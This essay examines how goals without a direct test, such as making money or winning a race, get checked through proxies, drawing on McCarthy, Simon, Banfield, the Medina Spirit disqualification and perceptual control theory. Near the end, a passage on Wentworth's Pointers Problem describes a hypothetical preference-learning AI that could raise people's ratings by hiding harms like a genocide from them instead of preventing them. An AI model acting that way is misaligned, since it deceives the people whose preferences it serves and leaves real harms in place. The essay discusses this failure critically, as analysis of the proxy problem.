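# How abstract goals such as making money or winning a competition can be checked

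## Goals that come with a test and goals that do not

A goal here is a state of affairs that somebody acts, or builds a device, to bring about. Some goals come with a test. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with the setting on the dial, and turns the heating on or off. Making money has no such built-in test. A full till or a healthy bank balance is relevant evidence, but neither is enough to establish that a person has met the goal. The same is true of running a good school and often of winning a competition. For such goals, the agent or whoever designed it has to decide what evidence will count as success. Work on problem solving, planning, measurement and economics is relevant to how to make that decision and what goes wrong when people make it badly.

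The *success condition* is the fact that must hold before anyone can truly say that the agent has reached its goal. For the thermostat, the condition is that the air in the room is at, say, 70 degrees Fahrenheit. For the person, it is roughly that they end up with more than they started with, after all costs. A *success signal* is something observable that an agent or designer treats as evidence that the success condition holds, such as the thermostat's sensor reading or perhaps the person's bank balance. Both the thermostat and the person depend on a signal. The thermostat's sensor responds to the temperature at one spot on one wall, so a lamp directly beneath it will switch off the heating in a cold room. This is a *false success*, where the signal indicates that the agent has reached its goal when it has not. A draft across the sensor in a warm room produces the opposite error, a *missed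 success*.

Unlike the person, the thermostat has a *perceptual test*, a rule that determines from present sensory input alone whether a goal has been achieved. "Reading at or above 70" is such a rule. A bank balance does not provide one for making money, because the same $50,000 may belong to someone who earned it this year, someone who had twice as much in January, or someone who borrowed it all last week. An *abstract goal* is a goal whose achievement an agent cannot determine from what it perceives at one moment. A person with an abstract goal usually picks a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the success condition to judge or steer action, such as monthly sales. The person can use sales to compare two ways of spending a day, even when neither would make them rich.

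Testing a goal by perception requires both a reading and a target. A Living Control Systems text in the tradition of perceptual control theory (the view that organisms act to keep their perceptions at set values) gives the example of a driver holding a steady speed. The driver can judge speed from the sight of the road and the noise of the engine and wind, but usually only roughly. A speedometer gives a better reading, but the driver still needs a target speed, such as the legal limit, to decide whether to press or release the pedal. The goal "make money" lacks both, because no dial shows the quantity and the phrase doesn't specify an amount at which to stop.

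### A loop that ends only on a test

In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) based their account of behavior on tests. Behaviorists had explained learned behavior by the reflex arc, in which a stimulus sets off a response. The three psychologists argued that something between stimulus and response has to monitor progress. They called their basic unit of behavior the T.O.T.E., for "test, operate, test, exit."

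TECFA's *Information Processing Theory (G. Miller)*, a short summary of the theory, uses the standard example of hammering a nail. The carpenter first tests whether the nail is flush with the surface. If it sticks up, the carpenter operates, which includes a smaller test of whether the hammer is up. The carpenter raises the hammer if it isn't, and then strikes the nail. The carpenter repeats this cycle, starting with the first test, until the nail is flush, and then exits, which means going on to the next step in the plan.

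Without a test, the carpenter would keep hammering until they got tired or someone took the hammer away, and either would interrupt the job without finishing it. Telling the carpenter to stop after five blows would reliably end the hammering, but only because "have I struck five times?" is itself a test, and the carpenter would then stop regardless of how far the nail had gone in. So the loop cannot finish without a test, and nothing inside the loop checks whether the test is the right one.

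A carpenter hammering a nail can look at it to check whether it is flush. Someone trying to make money has nothing comparable to look at, so the loop of acting and checking either goes on forever or needs a substitute test, such as whether there is a million dollars in the account. The loop can then end, but it will end at a million dollars even if the money is a loan.

### Tests that can only say yes

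In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, written in 1952 and published in 1956, McCarthy asks what a machine would need in order to solve intellectual problems. He calls a problem well-defined if there is a test that one can apply to a proposed solution. The test must confirm a right answer in a finite number of steps. If the answer is wrong, the test may either reject it in a finite number of steps or run forever without giving a verdict.

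Suppose the goal is to find a computer program that eventually stops. The obvious test is to run each candidate. A program that stops does so after a finite number of steps and passes. If a program runs forever, so does the test, and an observer never learns that the candidate was wrong, because it looks the same as a good program that is slow to stop.

McCarthy put every well-defined problem into a single mathematical form. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that follows fixed rules one step at a time, and he took it that a Turing machine could carry out any test. Number the machines, and write $f_m(n)$ for the result that machine $m$ produces from input $n$, if it ever finishes. A problem is then a pair $(m, r)$, and solving it means finding a number $g(m,r)$ such that

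$$f_m(g(m,r)) = r.$$

Machine $m$ is the test, the input is the proposed solution, and $r$ is the output that counts as a pass. Solving the problem means working backward from $r$ to an input that makes $m$ output $r$, which is the "inversion" in the title.

A crude search can always find a solution, if one exists, by trying every number. Machine $m$ may run forever on some inputs, so the search can't wait for each input to finish before trying the next. Instead, it runs the first input for one step, then the first two inputs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. An input that solves the problem does so after a finite number of steps, so the search eventually finds it. If no input solves the problem, the search never ends. In McCarthy's words, the searching machine "will never know enough to give up." No better design avoids this in general, because no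 Turing machine can decide in every case whether a solution exists.

The carpenter's loop would do badly here because its test would never finish on the first bad candidate, so it would neither hammer nor exit. Rationing avoids this by treating an unfinished test as a provisional no and returning to it later with more time. Many ordinary goals have the same asymmetry, in that success is clear when it happens but failure may never be confirmed. A prospector who strikes oil knows it that day, but one who has found nothing may be in the wrong county or ten feet short, and has to decide how long to keep drilling without knowing which.

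McCarthy had a low opinion of the crude search as a practical method, and compared it to looking for the proof of a conjecture by checking all possible English essays in some order. He objected more fundamentally that such methods have no measure of partial success. A carpenter can see that a nail sticking up half an inch is nearer to flush than one sticking up two inches, and can use that to guide the work. A pass-or-fail test gives no such guidance until the searcher finds a solution. McCarthy suggested trying a search method on simpler problems already known to have simple solutions before running it for many steps on the hard one. Performance on easy problems would then be a proxy, in the sense used above, for promise on hard ones.

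The paper ends with a remark that applies to most of what people want. McCarthy wrote that not every worthwhile problem is well-defined. In particular, a problem is not well-defined if it has more or less satisfactory answers and nobody can decide in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be improved. For someone who wants to make money, a shop that pays the rent is a satisfactory answer, but no test can settle whether a different shop or trade would have been better. The owner could adopt a less demanding goal that can be tested, such as owning any business that clears $60,000 a year, but that would leave the original problem unsolved. In a 1982 commentary, McCarthy recalled that the paper's approach had not seemed promising even at the time. It worked backward from the test alone, without using common sense or knowledge of the subject.

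### What else a well-structured problem needs

Herbert Simon, who studied organizations as well as writing some of the first problem-solving programs, thought that a test was only the beginning. Even the General Problem Solver, a program that he discusses at length and that worked by reducing differences between a present state and a desired one, could not start until someone had supplied a description of the solution or a test for having reached it, and it needed several other things besides. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, gathers the requirements that people had at one time or another put forward for calling a problem well structured:

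1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical process for applying it.
2. At least one "problem space," a system of descriptions, can represent the starting state, the goal state and every state that the solver may reach or consider on the way.
3. The same kind of space can represent the moves from state to state, including moves that the solver merely considers and could not legally make.
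4. Any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem fits into one or more such spaces.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the represented effects of each action match the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Simon did not regard the list as a formal definition. A problem is well structured to the extent that it meets some or all of the requirements, and whether it meets them depends partly on how powerful the solver is.

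In formal logic, a mechanical proof checker makes the criterion for a successful proof about as definite as it could be. But a person looking for a proof may use a truth table, an analogy with another proof, or an argument about the logic from outside it, and none of these belongs to the space of formulas in which the problem was first stated. If a well-structured problem must have all such resources specified in advance, then finding proofs is an ill-structured problem, even though it has a perfect test. The reverse case matters more for abstract goals. Someone could map out every possible move in a business and still not have settled what would count as success.

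In Simon's examples, goals are hard to check mainly because the computation is impracticable, as he illustrates with chess. The rules determine who has won a finished game and, in principle, which move is best in any position, since one could follow every line of play to its end and compare the results. But there are far too many lines to follow, so a program replaces "best move" with an approximate evaluation function that gives each position a score. One early program by Newell, Shaw and Simon proposed moves under separate subgoals, such as control of the center and safety of the king, each of which it could detect on the board.

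Simon describes the result as an approximate kind of "chess" in which winning means getting the highest value of the evaluation function. This second game is well structured, but a program can find the top-scoring move every time and still lose at real chess. Simon cited the modest ability of the best programs of his day as evidence of this gap. That evidence no longer holds, since programs now beat every human player. Better proxies have made their estimates very good, but programs still choose most of their moves by estimate because nobody has calculated the game through to the end.

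A move on a real board also has consequences that the player cannot undo and often did not foresee. When the opponent replies unexpectedly, the player has to calculate again from a position they had not planned for. Simon concluded that chess may be well structured "in the small," when the player is considering a single move, but is ill structured "in the large," over a whole game, because the player must repeatedly redefine the problem.

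### The architect's missing criterion

The rules of chess at least define winning, but an architect who designs a house without using a standard plan starts with no definite criterion for a good result and no mechanical way to apply one. The client mentions the size of the family, the number of rooms and a budget, which Simon says the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it as a constraint. Even after long conversations, the goal is mostly unspecified. Simon borrows a comparison from Walter Reitman, who had studied a composer thinking aloud while writing a fugue. The composer's main constraint at the start was that the finished piece be a fugue, and almost all the others came up during the work.

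In Simon's account, the architect breaks "house" into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. The architect gets the requirements for each component on reaching it, from memory, handbooks or specialists. When thinking about the heating, for example, the architect recalls that the system should hold the house at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside, and that the walls lose heat at a certain rate. The vague project of designing a good house now includes a goal that could be checked with a thermostat. Simon describes a solver that is always working on some well-structured subproblem, while a second process notices features of the work so far and retrieves new constraints and subgoals from memory.

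He acknowledges that when tests turn up one at a time, a change made to pass one can make the design fail an earlier one. The architect fits the staircase, then moves a wall a month later to improve the kitchen, having forgotten why the staircase needed the wall where it was. The finished design may pass every test the architect thinks of at the end but fail some that it once passed, without the architect knowing. Other criteria never come to mind, so a house can pass every test anyone applied and the people who move in can still find it a bad house.

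A finished building may also behave in ways its designer did not foresee. Architects make models and renderings because these predict the finished structure better than plans do, but they still don't predict it well enough. Simon observes that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, though Wright surely did not design them to. Nobody predicted how New York's air would affect the color of the Seagram Building. Simon contrasts these cases with Terry Winograd's well-known program, which manipulated toy blocks in a simulated world. The program had a complete and accurate description of its blocks, so anything it proved about them was true. A designer who makes up the world as well as the goal can ensure that the signal always matches the success condition, which architects and shopkeepers cannot do.

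### Are there any well-structured problems?

Simon concluded from this that the problems the world presents are best regarded as ill structured. In his view, it is hardly an exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, "only ISPs that have been formalized for problem solvers" (ISP is his abbreviation for an ill-structured problem).

The thermostat supports Simon's claim. People put in heating to be comfortable, which depends on drafts, damp, clothing and whether they are ill. The problem got a clear test when an engineer decided to use the temperature at one point on a wall instead. Puzzles fit the claim less well. Simon mentions the one about missionaries and cannibals who have to cross a river together, but its rules are the whole problem, and nobody made them by simplifying a vaguer one. A person can also simply want a door shut and see that it is. But people mostly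 want doors shut for a reason, such as keeping the heat in or the dog out, and they have to check separately whether shutting the door achieves that. Simon's "hardly exaggerates" seems about right. His claim is true of goals that matter because of something beyond themselves, and making money is one of those for nearly everybody.

If he is right, one could object that the real work lies in structuring the problem, and that a program given the finished formulation does only what remains. Simon repeats an answer that he and Allen Newell had given the year before. If structuring were the whole difficulty, only the first in a series of tasks from the same environment would be a problem, because a person could reuse the same problem space and methods for the rest. The later tasks are evidently still problems, since someone who learned the rules of chess decades ago still finds the next game hard.

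The reply answers the extreme form of the objection by showing that solving a problem still takes work after it has been structured. It does not show that the structuring was easy, or that whoever did it chose a good criterion. Simon himself grants that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring problems, and only a fraction into solving them once they are structured. The reply also relies on cases like chess, where one formulation serves for every later task. A trader whose test of a good year was a rising share price may have to revise that test whenever the market changes, and so may never finish structuring the problem.

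### Vague ends in organizations

A large organization cannot rely on one architect to remember all the criteria for a design. Simon quotes a description from the 1920s of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The Sea Lords first stated in general terms the speed, armor and offensive power they wanted, goals that no test had produced. Some fourteen departments, including engines, guns, torpedoes and signals, then added their own requirements in turn. Where these conflicted, a round-table conference settled on the compromises that would least impair the ship. Each department had a fairly definite subproblem, and consulting them all was a way to make sure that no criterion was forgotten, which a lone architect has trouble doing.

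In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Simon called a goal operational if people can test which actions serve it, and non-operational if they cannot. A non-operational goal can still guide action, but only through subgoals that do have tests. For example, "a powerful navy" would be a non-operational goal, while a top speed in knots would be an operational one. The distinction is close to McCarthy's, but McCarthy asked for a test of finished solutions, whereas an administrator mostly needs to compare courses of action before anything is finished.

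In *Ends and Means in Planning*, the political scientist Edward Banfield (1959) defines an end as an image of a future state of affairs toward which action is oriented. The image may be extremely vague, and planners may then have to reduce it to specific or "operational" terms before they can use it to choose between real alternatives. They also have to spell out in full anything that the statement of the end leaves out.

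The part left out is often what Banfield calls the contextual part of an end. The active part is what people are actually seeking, while the contextual part consists of things they are not seeking but cannot sacrifice without loss. His illustration is a man who burned down his house to get the rats out of the cellar. "No rats in the cellar" is a good perceptual test, and the man passed it, but he had reduced his end wrongly, since he presumably wanted a house without rats in it. Somebody who wants to make money likewise wants, without saying so, to keep their friends and stay out of prison, and a test that measures only money will not detect the loss of either. Where the parts of an end conflict, the planner also has to work out how much of one is worth how much of another in the situations the plan may lead to. Banfield's example is whether some increase in driving safety justifies some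 amount of damage to a beautiful view.

Banfield and a colleague, Martin Meyerson, had watched the Chicago Housing Authority at work. They expected the agency, one of the best run of its kind in the country, to come at least roughly close to this model of how planning should work, but it did not. The law stated the aims of housing policy so generally that they were virtually meaningless, and the five commissioners never asked themselves exactly what they were trying to accomplish. One of the agency's aims was to put up as many homes for poorer families as it could, and another was not to spread racial segregation. These aims conflicted, and there was no basis for deciding which should give way or by how much. Once a site met some minimal technical conditions, its selection depended mostly on whether the local alderman would support the project.

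Banfield thought the vagueness was useful. Stated ends unify an organization and justify it to outsiders, but they have to be vague and high-sounding to do so, because they become controversial when reduced to their real content. Had the authority tried to formulate its ends on race, he wrote, it "would certainly have destroyed itself at once." That is a strong prediction to base on a single agency. Banfield himself called it perhaps a rather extreme case and regretted that there was no body of case studies to compare it with. Still, the mechanism is plausible. People who agree on "good housing" may agree only because nobody has yet said what would count as having provided it, and a usable test would end the agreement. An organization in that position has a reason to go without a test, besides the difficulty of finding one.

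The owner of a firm whose only goal is profit cannot tell by looking at the till whether the firm has made any. "Make money" still seems like a model of an operational goal, because such a firm has a single active end and a unit to count it in. The firm also seems to avoid most of the difficulty of weighing consequences, which Banfield allows would not be great if a common numerical index, such as prices, could express all the values at stake.

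## Why making money and winning cannot simply be seen

Profit can be measured in dollars but still cannot be seen. Suppose two shop owners each start with $1,000 and spend $600 of it on stock. One sells everything for $1,200. The other sells nothing, has to throw the stock away, and borrows $1,200. Both now have $1,600 in the till, though one is $600 better off than at the start and the other is $600 worse off. Anyone who judged their profit only by looking at the cash would have to judge both the same, and would be wrong about at least one of them.

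The same argument works for any goal with a pair of cases like this:

1. A perceptual test depends only on present input, so the same input always produces the same verdict.
2. Two situations can produce the same input even though the agent has achieved the goal in one and not in the other.
3. Therefore no perceptual test gives the right verdict in both.

Let $h(s)$ be what the agent perceives in situation $s$, where a situation includes the past as well as the present. Let $G(s)$ be 1 if the agent has achieved the goal and 0 if not. A perceptual test $T$ depends only on $h(s)$. If $h(s)=h(s')$, the test gives the same result in both situations, so if $G(s)\neq G(s')$, it is wrong in one of them.

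The inference seems valid, so the conclusion depends on whether such pairs exist. Roboticists call the phenomenon perceptual aliasing. *Robust Active Perception via Data-association aware Belief Space planning* (2016) defines two scenes as exactly aliased if, ignoring noise, some view of one gives the same observation as some view of the other. For example, a robot that sees a gray door and a fire extinguisher may be on any floor of the building. The paper also defines a looser kind of aliasing, in which the two scenes are only about equally likely to produce the observation.

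The argument doesn't show how often a test will be wrong. If 95 of every 100 shops with $1,600 in the till were in profit, the rule "$1,600 means profit" would be useful, even though it would be wrong about the other five.

Strictly, the argument also applies to thermostats, as the lamp under the sensor shows, but moving the sensor or adding more can fix that. No arrangement of cameras around the till would distinguish the two shop owners, because they differ in what they sold and borrowed earlier.

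*Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes two early remedies for aliasing, where different states look the same to a reinforcement learning program (one that learns from rewards). One program identified ambiguous states and avoided them, while another built up a short-term memory to tell them apart. A shop owner can do either. An owner who never borrows and holds no stock will find the till much easier to interpret, and one who borrows and holds stock can keep a ledger.

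Research on planning can be used to describe what the ledger does in general terms. The agent in *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) keeps track of the set $b$ of states it still considers possible, and updates it after each action and observation. The agent can be certain of success only when every state in $b$ is also in the set of goal states $S_G$, written $b \subseteq S_G$. An entry in the ledger removes some states from $b$, but only if somebody observed the relevant fact and wrote it down.

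### Where the missing facts are

Some facts are merely hidden. A trader with a sealed box of umbrellas may not know that the ones at the bottom have rusted, but anyone who opened the box could see the rust. A closer look or a better instrument may be enough to check a goal that depends only on hidden facts.

Other facts depend on institutions. The philosopher John Searle argues that people create and maintain money, property, government and marriage through a kind of declaration. *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* explains that people collectively assign a "status function" to something that already exists. A piece of paper can serve as a means of payment because people recognize it as money. Searle's formula is "X counts as Y in context C." Somebody looking at a banknote sees X, the paper. The note looks the same after a government withdraws it, because whether it is also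 Y, money, depends on what other people accept.

Searle wrote in 1995 that some physical object must always underlie the status of money, even if it is only "a blip on a computer disk." In *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange with Searle about his book of that name, Barry Smith objected that nobody can buy anything with a blip. Smith thought the blip was a record that represents money, not money itself. Searle later conceded that electronic money involves no object that has the status of money. If so, an owner who checks a bank balance on a screen sees a record of something that has no appearance of its own.

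Some facts about an event depend on what happens later. *On the puzzle of the changing past* (Iacona, 2016) describes how its author smoked a cigarette outside an airport in 2010, gave the rest of the pack to the first smoker he saw, and never smoked again. "That was my last cigarette" seems to be about that day, but its truth depends on what he does for the rest of his life. Even a perfect recording of the scene would not show whether he had quit. Likewise, a recording of a shop's sale would not show whether the customer will get a refund next week.

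Many goals also involve a comparison. The winner of the Tour de France is the rider with the lowest overall time, so a cyclist could ride it in exactly the same time in two different years and win only once. Somebody can look up the rivals' times. But when a shopkeeper's sales rise by a tenth after an advertisement, the comparison is with what sales would have been without it. Nobody can observe those sales, so the shopkeeper has to estimate them, perhaps from similar shops that did not advertise.

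Finally, a goal may be vague. "Make money" does not specify the amount, the date or the acceptable means, so two people could know every relevant fact and still disagree about whether someone who cleared $1 in a year, or sold the family car for cash, had succeeded. The no-perceptual-test argument depends on each situation having a correct verdict, so it does not apply until somebody settles these questions. The goal's owner can settle them by deciding on "at least $5,000 after costs by December, without borrowing," but that is a decision about what to want, which cannot be made just by looking.

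### What the stall made

Suppose a woman opens a market stall with $1,000 in cash. She buys umbrellas for $600, sells some that cost her $400 for $700, and borrows $500. Leaving aside rent, interest and tax, she now has $1,600 in her cash box, the same as the two shop owners. Several figures could describe how she has done:

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in cash | $700 + $500 − $600 | +$600 |
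| Revenue | Price of the umbrellas sold | $700 |
| Accounting profit | $700 − $400 | +$300 |
| Accounting profit if the unsold umbrellas are worthless | $700 − $400 − $200 | +$100 |
| Economic profit, if she gave up $400 in wages | $300 − $400 | −$100 |

Accounting profit leaves out the loan, because she owes as much as she received. It counts the $200 worth of unsold umbrellas as property she still has. Economic profit also subtracts the $400 in wages she could have earned by spending her time on something else.

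"Making money" can mean several things. Suppose a woman who sells umbrellas started with $1,000 and now has $1,600 in cash and $200 in umbrellas, but owes a lender $500. Revenue is the easiest measure to rule out, since a stall selling $20 bills for $10 each would have plenty of it. The change in her cash matters if a bill is due on Friday, but $500 of the $600 increase is owed to the lender. Accounting profit is closest to the ordinary meaning. What she has, less her debt, comes to $1,300, so if a friend asks whether she made money, "yes, $300" is a fair answer. If the friend asks whether she should have taken a job instead, she also has to compare that $300 with what the job would have earned her, and she might find that the job would have left her $100 better off. A person can say "I want to make money" without having decided which of these questions they care about.

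Even after she decides, the $300 depends on what the box of unsold umbrellas is assumed to be worth. If that value is $v$, her accounting profit is $100 + v$, and her economic profit is $v - 300$. The table values the umbrellas at the $200 they cost, which gives $300 and −$100. But whether she chose well may depend on whether it rains next week and she can sell the rest. At 1.75 times their cost, the price she has been getting, they would bring in $350, and the stall would beat the job by $50, provided that she gives up no more paid work to sell them.

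### The horse that finished first

Winning looks easier to see than profit, since many contests are public and end at a finish line. On May 1, 2021, Medina Spirit crossed the line first in the Kentucky Derby, half a length ahead of Mandaloun. The stewards, who rule on race results, declared that order official. The racetrack, Churchill Downs, paid out bets accordingly, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Medina Spirit paid $26.20 to win.

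A drug test then found 21 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of betamethasone in the horse. *Medina Spirit stripped of Kentucky Derby victory due to positive drug test* (Graves, 2022) reports that Kentucky permits this steroid but bans it on race day. The trainer, Bob Baffert, at first denied wrongdoing but later acknowledged using an ointment that contained the steroid. On February 21, 2022, more than two months after the horse died, the stewards disqualified Medina Spirit. According to BloodHorse's *Medina Spirit Disqualified From 2021 Kentucky Derby Win* (2022), they moved him to last in the field of 19 and declared Mandaloun the winner, which entitled Mandaloun's owners to a purse of about $1.8 million.

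The state racing commission rejected an appeal in August 2023, TrueNicks reported. Baffert ended his court appeal the following January, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bob Baffert to end appeal of Medina Spirit's Kentucky Derby disqualification* (2024). Equibase explains that he and the horse's owner agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice," so they can never pursue the appeal again.

The bets stayed as they were. Anthony Mattera, who had bet on Mandaloun, sued along with eighteen other bettors, and a federal appeals court ruled against them. *Mattera v. Baffert* (Justia, 2024) relies on a Kentucky rule that the first order of finish marked "official" is final for betting purposes. A later change may affect the purse and the historical record, but the court treated a bet as a prediction of that first official order, which Mattera had predicted wrongly. In *Bettor Beware*, Rutecki (2024)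 defends the rule, arguing that without it, losing bettors would have a reason to sue, claiming that somebody had cheated.

Two years earlier, Maximum Security had also finished first in the Derby, but the stewards disqualified the horse for interference before they posted an official result (Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, 2024). Under the same finality rule, people who had bet on Maximum Security to win lost. A spectator at the finish line would have seen a horse come in first in 2019, in 2021 and in any ordinary year. But bets on that horse to win paid out only in 2021 and in an ordinary year, and its owner won the purse only in an ordinary year.

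People who bet on Medina Spirit to win the 2021 Derby achieved their goal when the official sign went up, and nothing afterward could undo it. The horse's owner seemed for nine months to have achieved his goal of winning the race, but in the end he had not. It is harder to say when Mandaloun's owners achieved theirs, and philosophers have argued over a similar case.

Cycling's governing body declared Lance Armstrong the winner of the 2000 Tour de France, then stripped him of the title in 2012 for doping. In *The puzzle of the changing past*, Barlassina and Del Prete (2014) write that "Armstrong won the Tour de France in 2000" seems true if said in 2002 and false if said at the end of 2012. Because the sentence is about 2000, they conclude that the past changed. They hold that only a competent authority's declaration makes someone the winner. They support this with the 1986 World Cup match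 in which Diego Maradona scored against England with his hand. The referee missed it, so Argentina won despite cheating. On this view, "Mandaloun won the Derby in May 2021" was false until February 2022 and true from then on.

Edward (2015), in *Did the Past Really Change in 2012?*, replies that the rules of a contest may determine the winner, whatever the authority declares. He imagines Bobby Fischer checkmating Boris Spassky behind closed doors and the chess authority then declaring Fischer the loser to teach him a lesson. Edward thinks Fischer has still won, even if he can never prove it. On this view, if the rules award a race to the first finisher without a banned drug in its system, Mandaloun won the Kentucky Derby on May 1, 2021, though nobody at the track knew it.

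Iacona suggests that even if authorities decide who wins, the ruling that counts may be the last one they ever make. Mandaloun's victory would then resemble the last cigarette, a fact about 2021 that depends on no one reversing the decision later. *Resolving the puzzle of the changing past* (2023) offers the simpler answer that "won" in such sentences means "officially won," so the official verdict changed without the past changing.

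The "officially won" reading explains how people talk without requiring the past to change. It does not settle what an owner should count as success. Edward's account fits the hidden drug well, but BloodHorse describes disqualification as the recommended penalty for that class of drug. If the stewards had any discretion, Mandaloun's win depended on their ruling as well as on the positive test. An owner who wanted the best finish by an eligible horse could date the success to May 2021, though nobody could have known it from watching the race. One who wanted the title had to wait until February 2022, and one who wanted to be sure of keeping it had to wait until January 2024.

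### Seeing the scoreboard

A sports fan may object that people often see their team win by looking at the scoreboard. The objection has some merit, because what people perceive depends on what they have learned. A chess player can see checkmate where a beginner sees only pieces. In Kentucky, the official order posted on the sign also determines which bets win rather than just indicating it, so a bettor who reads it correctly cannot be wrong about the result.

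The objection succeeds for that bettor. Kentucky has defined a winning bet in a way that lets people check it on the day, though this disappoints bettors like Mattera when the evidence changes. Most scoreboards are not authoritative in this way. An operator may enter the wrong number, and a lead at halftime only predicts the result. The Australian Football League's rules, which Moulis Legal describes, let the official scorer disregard an error in how an umpire signals a score and give the goal umpire a procedure for changing a decision. The rules thus distinguish the score from the signal that spectators see.

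Even a correct and final scoreboard may not show whether someone has achieved the goal they care about. Smit and Buekens (2023) point out that institutions can revise their judgments only under limited conditions, so the official record will almost inevitably differ from what the best evidence supports. A cyclist who wants the title can rely on that record, but one who wants to be the fastest rider without drugs needs facts that may never get into it.

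### Abstract goals as high-level perceptions

Perceptual control theory supports a deeper objection. William Powers, who set out the theory in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, proposed a hierarchy in which people build more abstract perceptions out of simpler ones. A later version has eleven levels, and the upper ones include relationships, categories, sequences, programs of if-then choices, and principles. On this view, the stall owner can see the cash, perceive how her income compares with her costs, and perceive from that whether she is making money. When the perception differs from what she wants, she acts to correct it. "Make money" would then have a perceptual test at a high level of the hierarchy. This would also explain how people can pursue abstract goals without stopping to define them.

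As psychology this may well be right, but more levels do not remove the aliasing. Let $o$ be the owner's present input. The lowest level computes a perception $p_1 = f_1(o)$, the next computes $p_2 = f_2(p_1)$, and so on upward. Every one of these is a function of $o$. If two situations produce the same $o$, they also produce the same perception at all eleven levels. Giving her a memory $m$ changes this, because $f(o,m)$ can differ between an owner who remembers taking out a loan and one who does not. But it cannot distinguish two situations that differ only in something she never observed, such as rust at the bottom of the box. She would perceive a profit in both cases and see nothing to correct. (She could define her goal in terms of the profit itself rather than her perception of it, but she would still have to infer whether she had made one.)

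The theory also doesn't specify how the stall owner's perception of profit should account for the loan, the stock and the wages. In *Levels of perception*, Powers (1992) acknowledged that the theory proposes what the levels are and how they are related, but doesn't explain how each derives from the one below. In *Closed Loop*, the Control Systems Group's quarterly, he says that he arrived at the eleven levels by examining real examples, and that he suspects eleven is too few. *Exploring the Hierarchy* (Marken, 2021) describes research on whether the control systems are nested as Powers proposed and on which kinds of perception each level controls. Good results on both questions would support the hierarchy, but people could have exactly the perceptions it describes and still be mistaken about their profits.

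Competitions raise a further difficulty. An exchange published in *Closed Loop* (Blom, Powers and colleagues, 1993) includes the objection that control which holds something steady does not suit top performance in sports. A high jumper wants to go as high as possible, so there is no set height to maintain. A defender of the theory could answer that the jumper aims for a particular bar and raises it after each success. High jumpers do compete this way, and each bar provides a clear test, but clearing a bar does not show that the jumper went as high as possible.

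## Achieving a goal and believing it achieved

People stop working toward a goal when they believe they have achieved it, which may be before or after they really have. *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, 1990) builds this into a logic of intention. In this logic, an agent has a *persistent goal* that a statement $p$ be true if it believes $p$ is false now, wants $p$ to be true later, and will not stop wanting this until it believes either that $p$ is true or that $p$ never will be.

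Suppose the owner of the umbrella stall wants to clear $5,000 by December. In November her ledger shows $5,200, so she closes the stall. But she has overlooked a $700 bill from her supplier and has only cleared $4,500. The definition allows her to stop there, though she is $500 short and has a month left in which she might have earned it. An error that made the goal look hopeless would also have led her to stop too soon. If the ledger had left out some sales instead, she would have kept working after reaching $5,000, losing some time but still achieving the goal.

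In Cohen and Levesque's definition, the agent persists until it believes $p$ is true. Telling it to persist until $p$ is true would make no practical difference, because it could only follow that rule by acting on a belief about $p$. An owner told to stop when she has cleared $5,000 would look at the ledger and close the stall on the same day as if she had been told to stop when she believed she had. The stopping rule therefore has to refer to belief, but the goal does not, and Cohen and Levesque keep belief out of it. An owner whose goal was to *believe* she had cleared $5,000 could reach it by throwing away bills unopened. That would not help an owner whose goal is to clear $5,000, so she has a reason to look behind the counter before she closes, though the definition does not specify how hard she should look.

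### Choosing by an estimate

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) applies the same distinction to an agent that reasons with probabilities. The agent, a simplified stand-in for a human, is Bayesian, so it assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and revises them as evidence comes in. Most of the variables in its model of the world are *latent*, meaning that the agent infers them and never observes them directly. Trees, cars and other people are latent because eyes receive only light. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. Yet the agent's utility, the number that measures how good an outcome is for it, depends mostly on latent variables.

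Let $x$ be what the agent has observed, $a$ an action, $z$ the latent variables and $u(z)$ the utility. The agent doesn't know $z$, so it cannot choose the action with the highest $u(z)$. It chooses the one with the highest expected utility instead:

$$\sum_z P(z \mid x,a)\,u(z).$$

Suppose the stall owner has made $300 if the umbrellas at the bottom of her sealed box are sound and $100 if they have rusted. She thinks there is a 75% chance that they are sound, so her expected profit is $250. She wants her actual profit, which is either $300 or $100, to be high. A hypnotist offers to make her certain that the umbrellas are sound. If she accepts, her estimate tomorrow will be $300. But by the probabilities she holds today, her expected profit is $250 whether she accepts or not, because hypnosis doesn't change the condition of the umbrellas. An agent that maximizes the formula above would therefore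 refuse to pay for the hypnosis, whereas an agent that tried to make its own later estimate as high as possible would pay up to $50.

People never learn many of the facts they care about. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. People also value the happiness of strangers whom they will never meet or even think about. Their choices give no evidence of how much they value that happiness, because they never make a choice that they expect to affect it.

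Wentworth describes an AI system that tries to learn a person's preferences by showing them pictures of two possible worlds and having them choose the better one. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country the person seldom hears about. None of the pictures shows it, so the person ranks the two worlds about equally. If a few pictures do show mass graves, they will probably show them in news broadcasts, and the system may infer that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news. The person's answers are honest, but each is only an estimate of how good a world is. A system that pursues high rankings can raise that estimate by hiding harms as well as by preventing them.

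The system could ask people to rank its possible actions instead of pictures of the results, but then people would have to predict what each action would do. Wentworth points out that there may be too many consequences for them to work through, and that their model of the world may be wrong. Some actions may not fit into the model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one.

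### Wishes about things that may not exist

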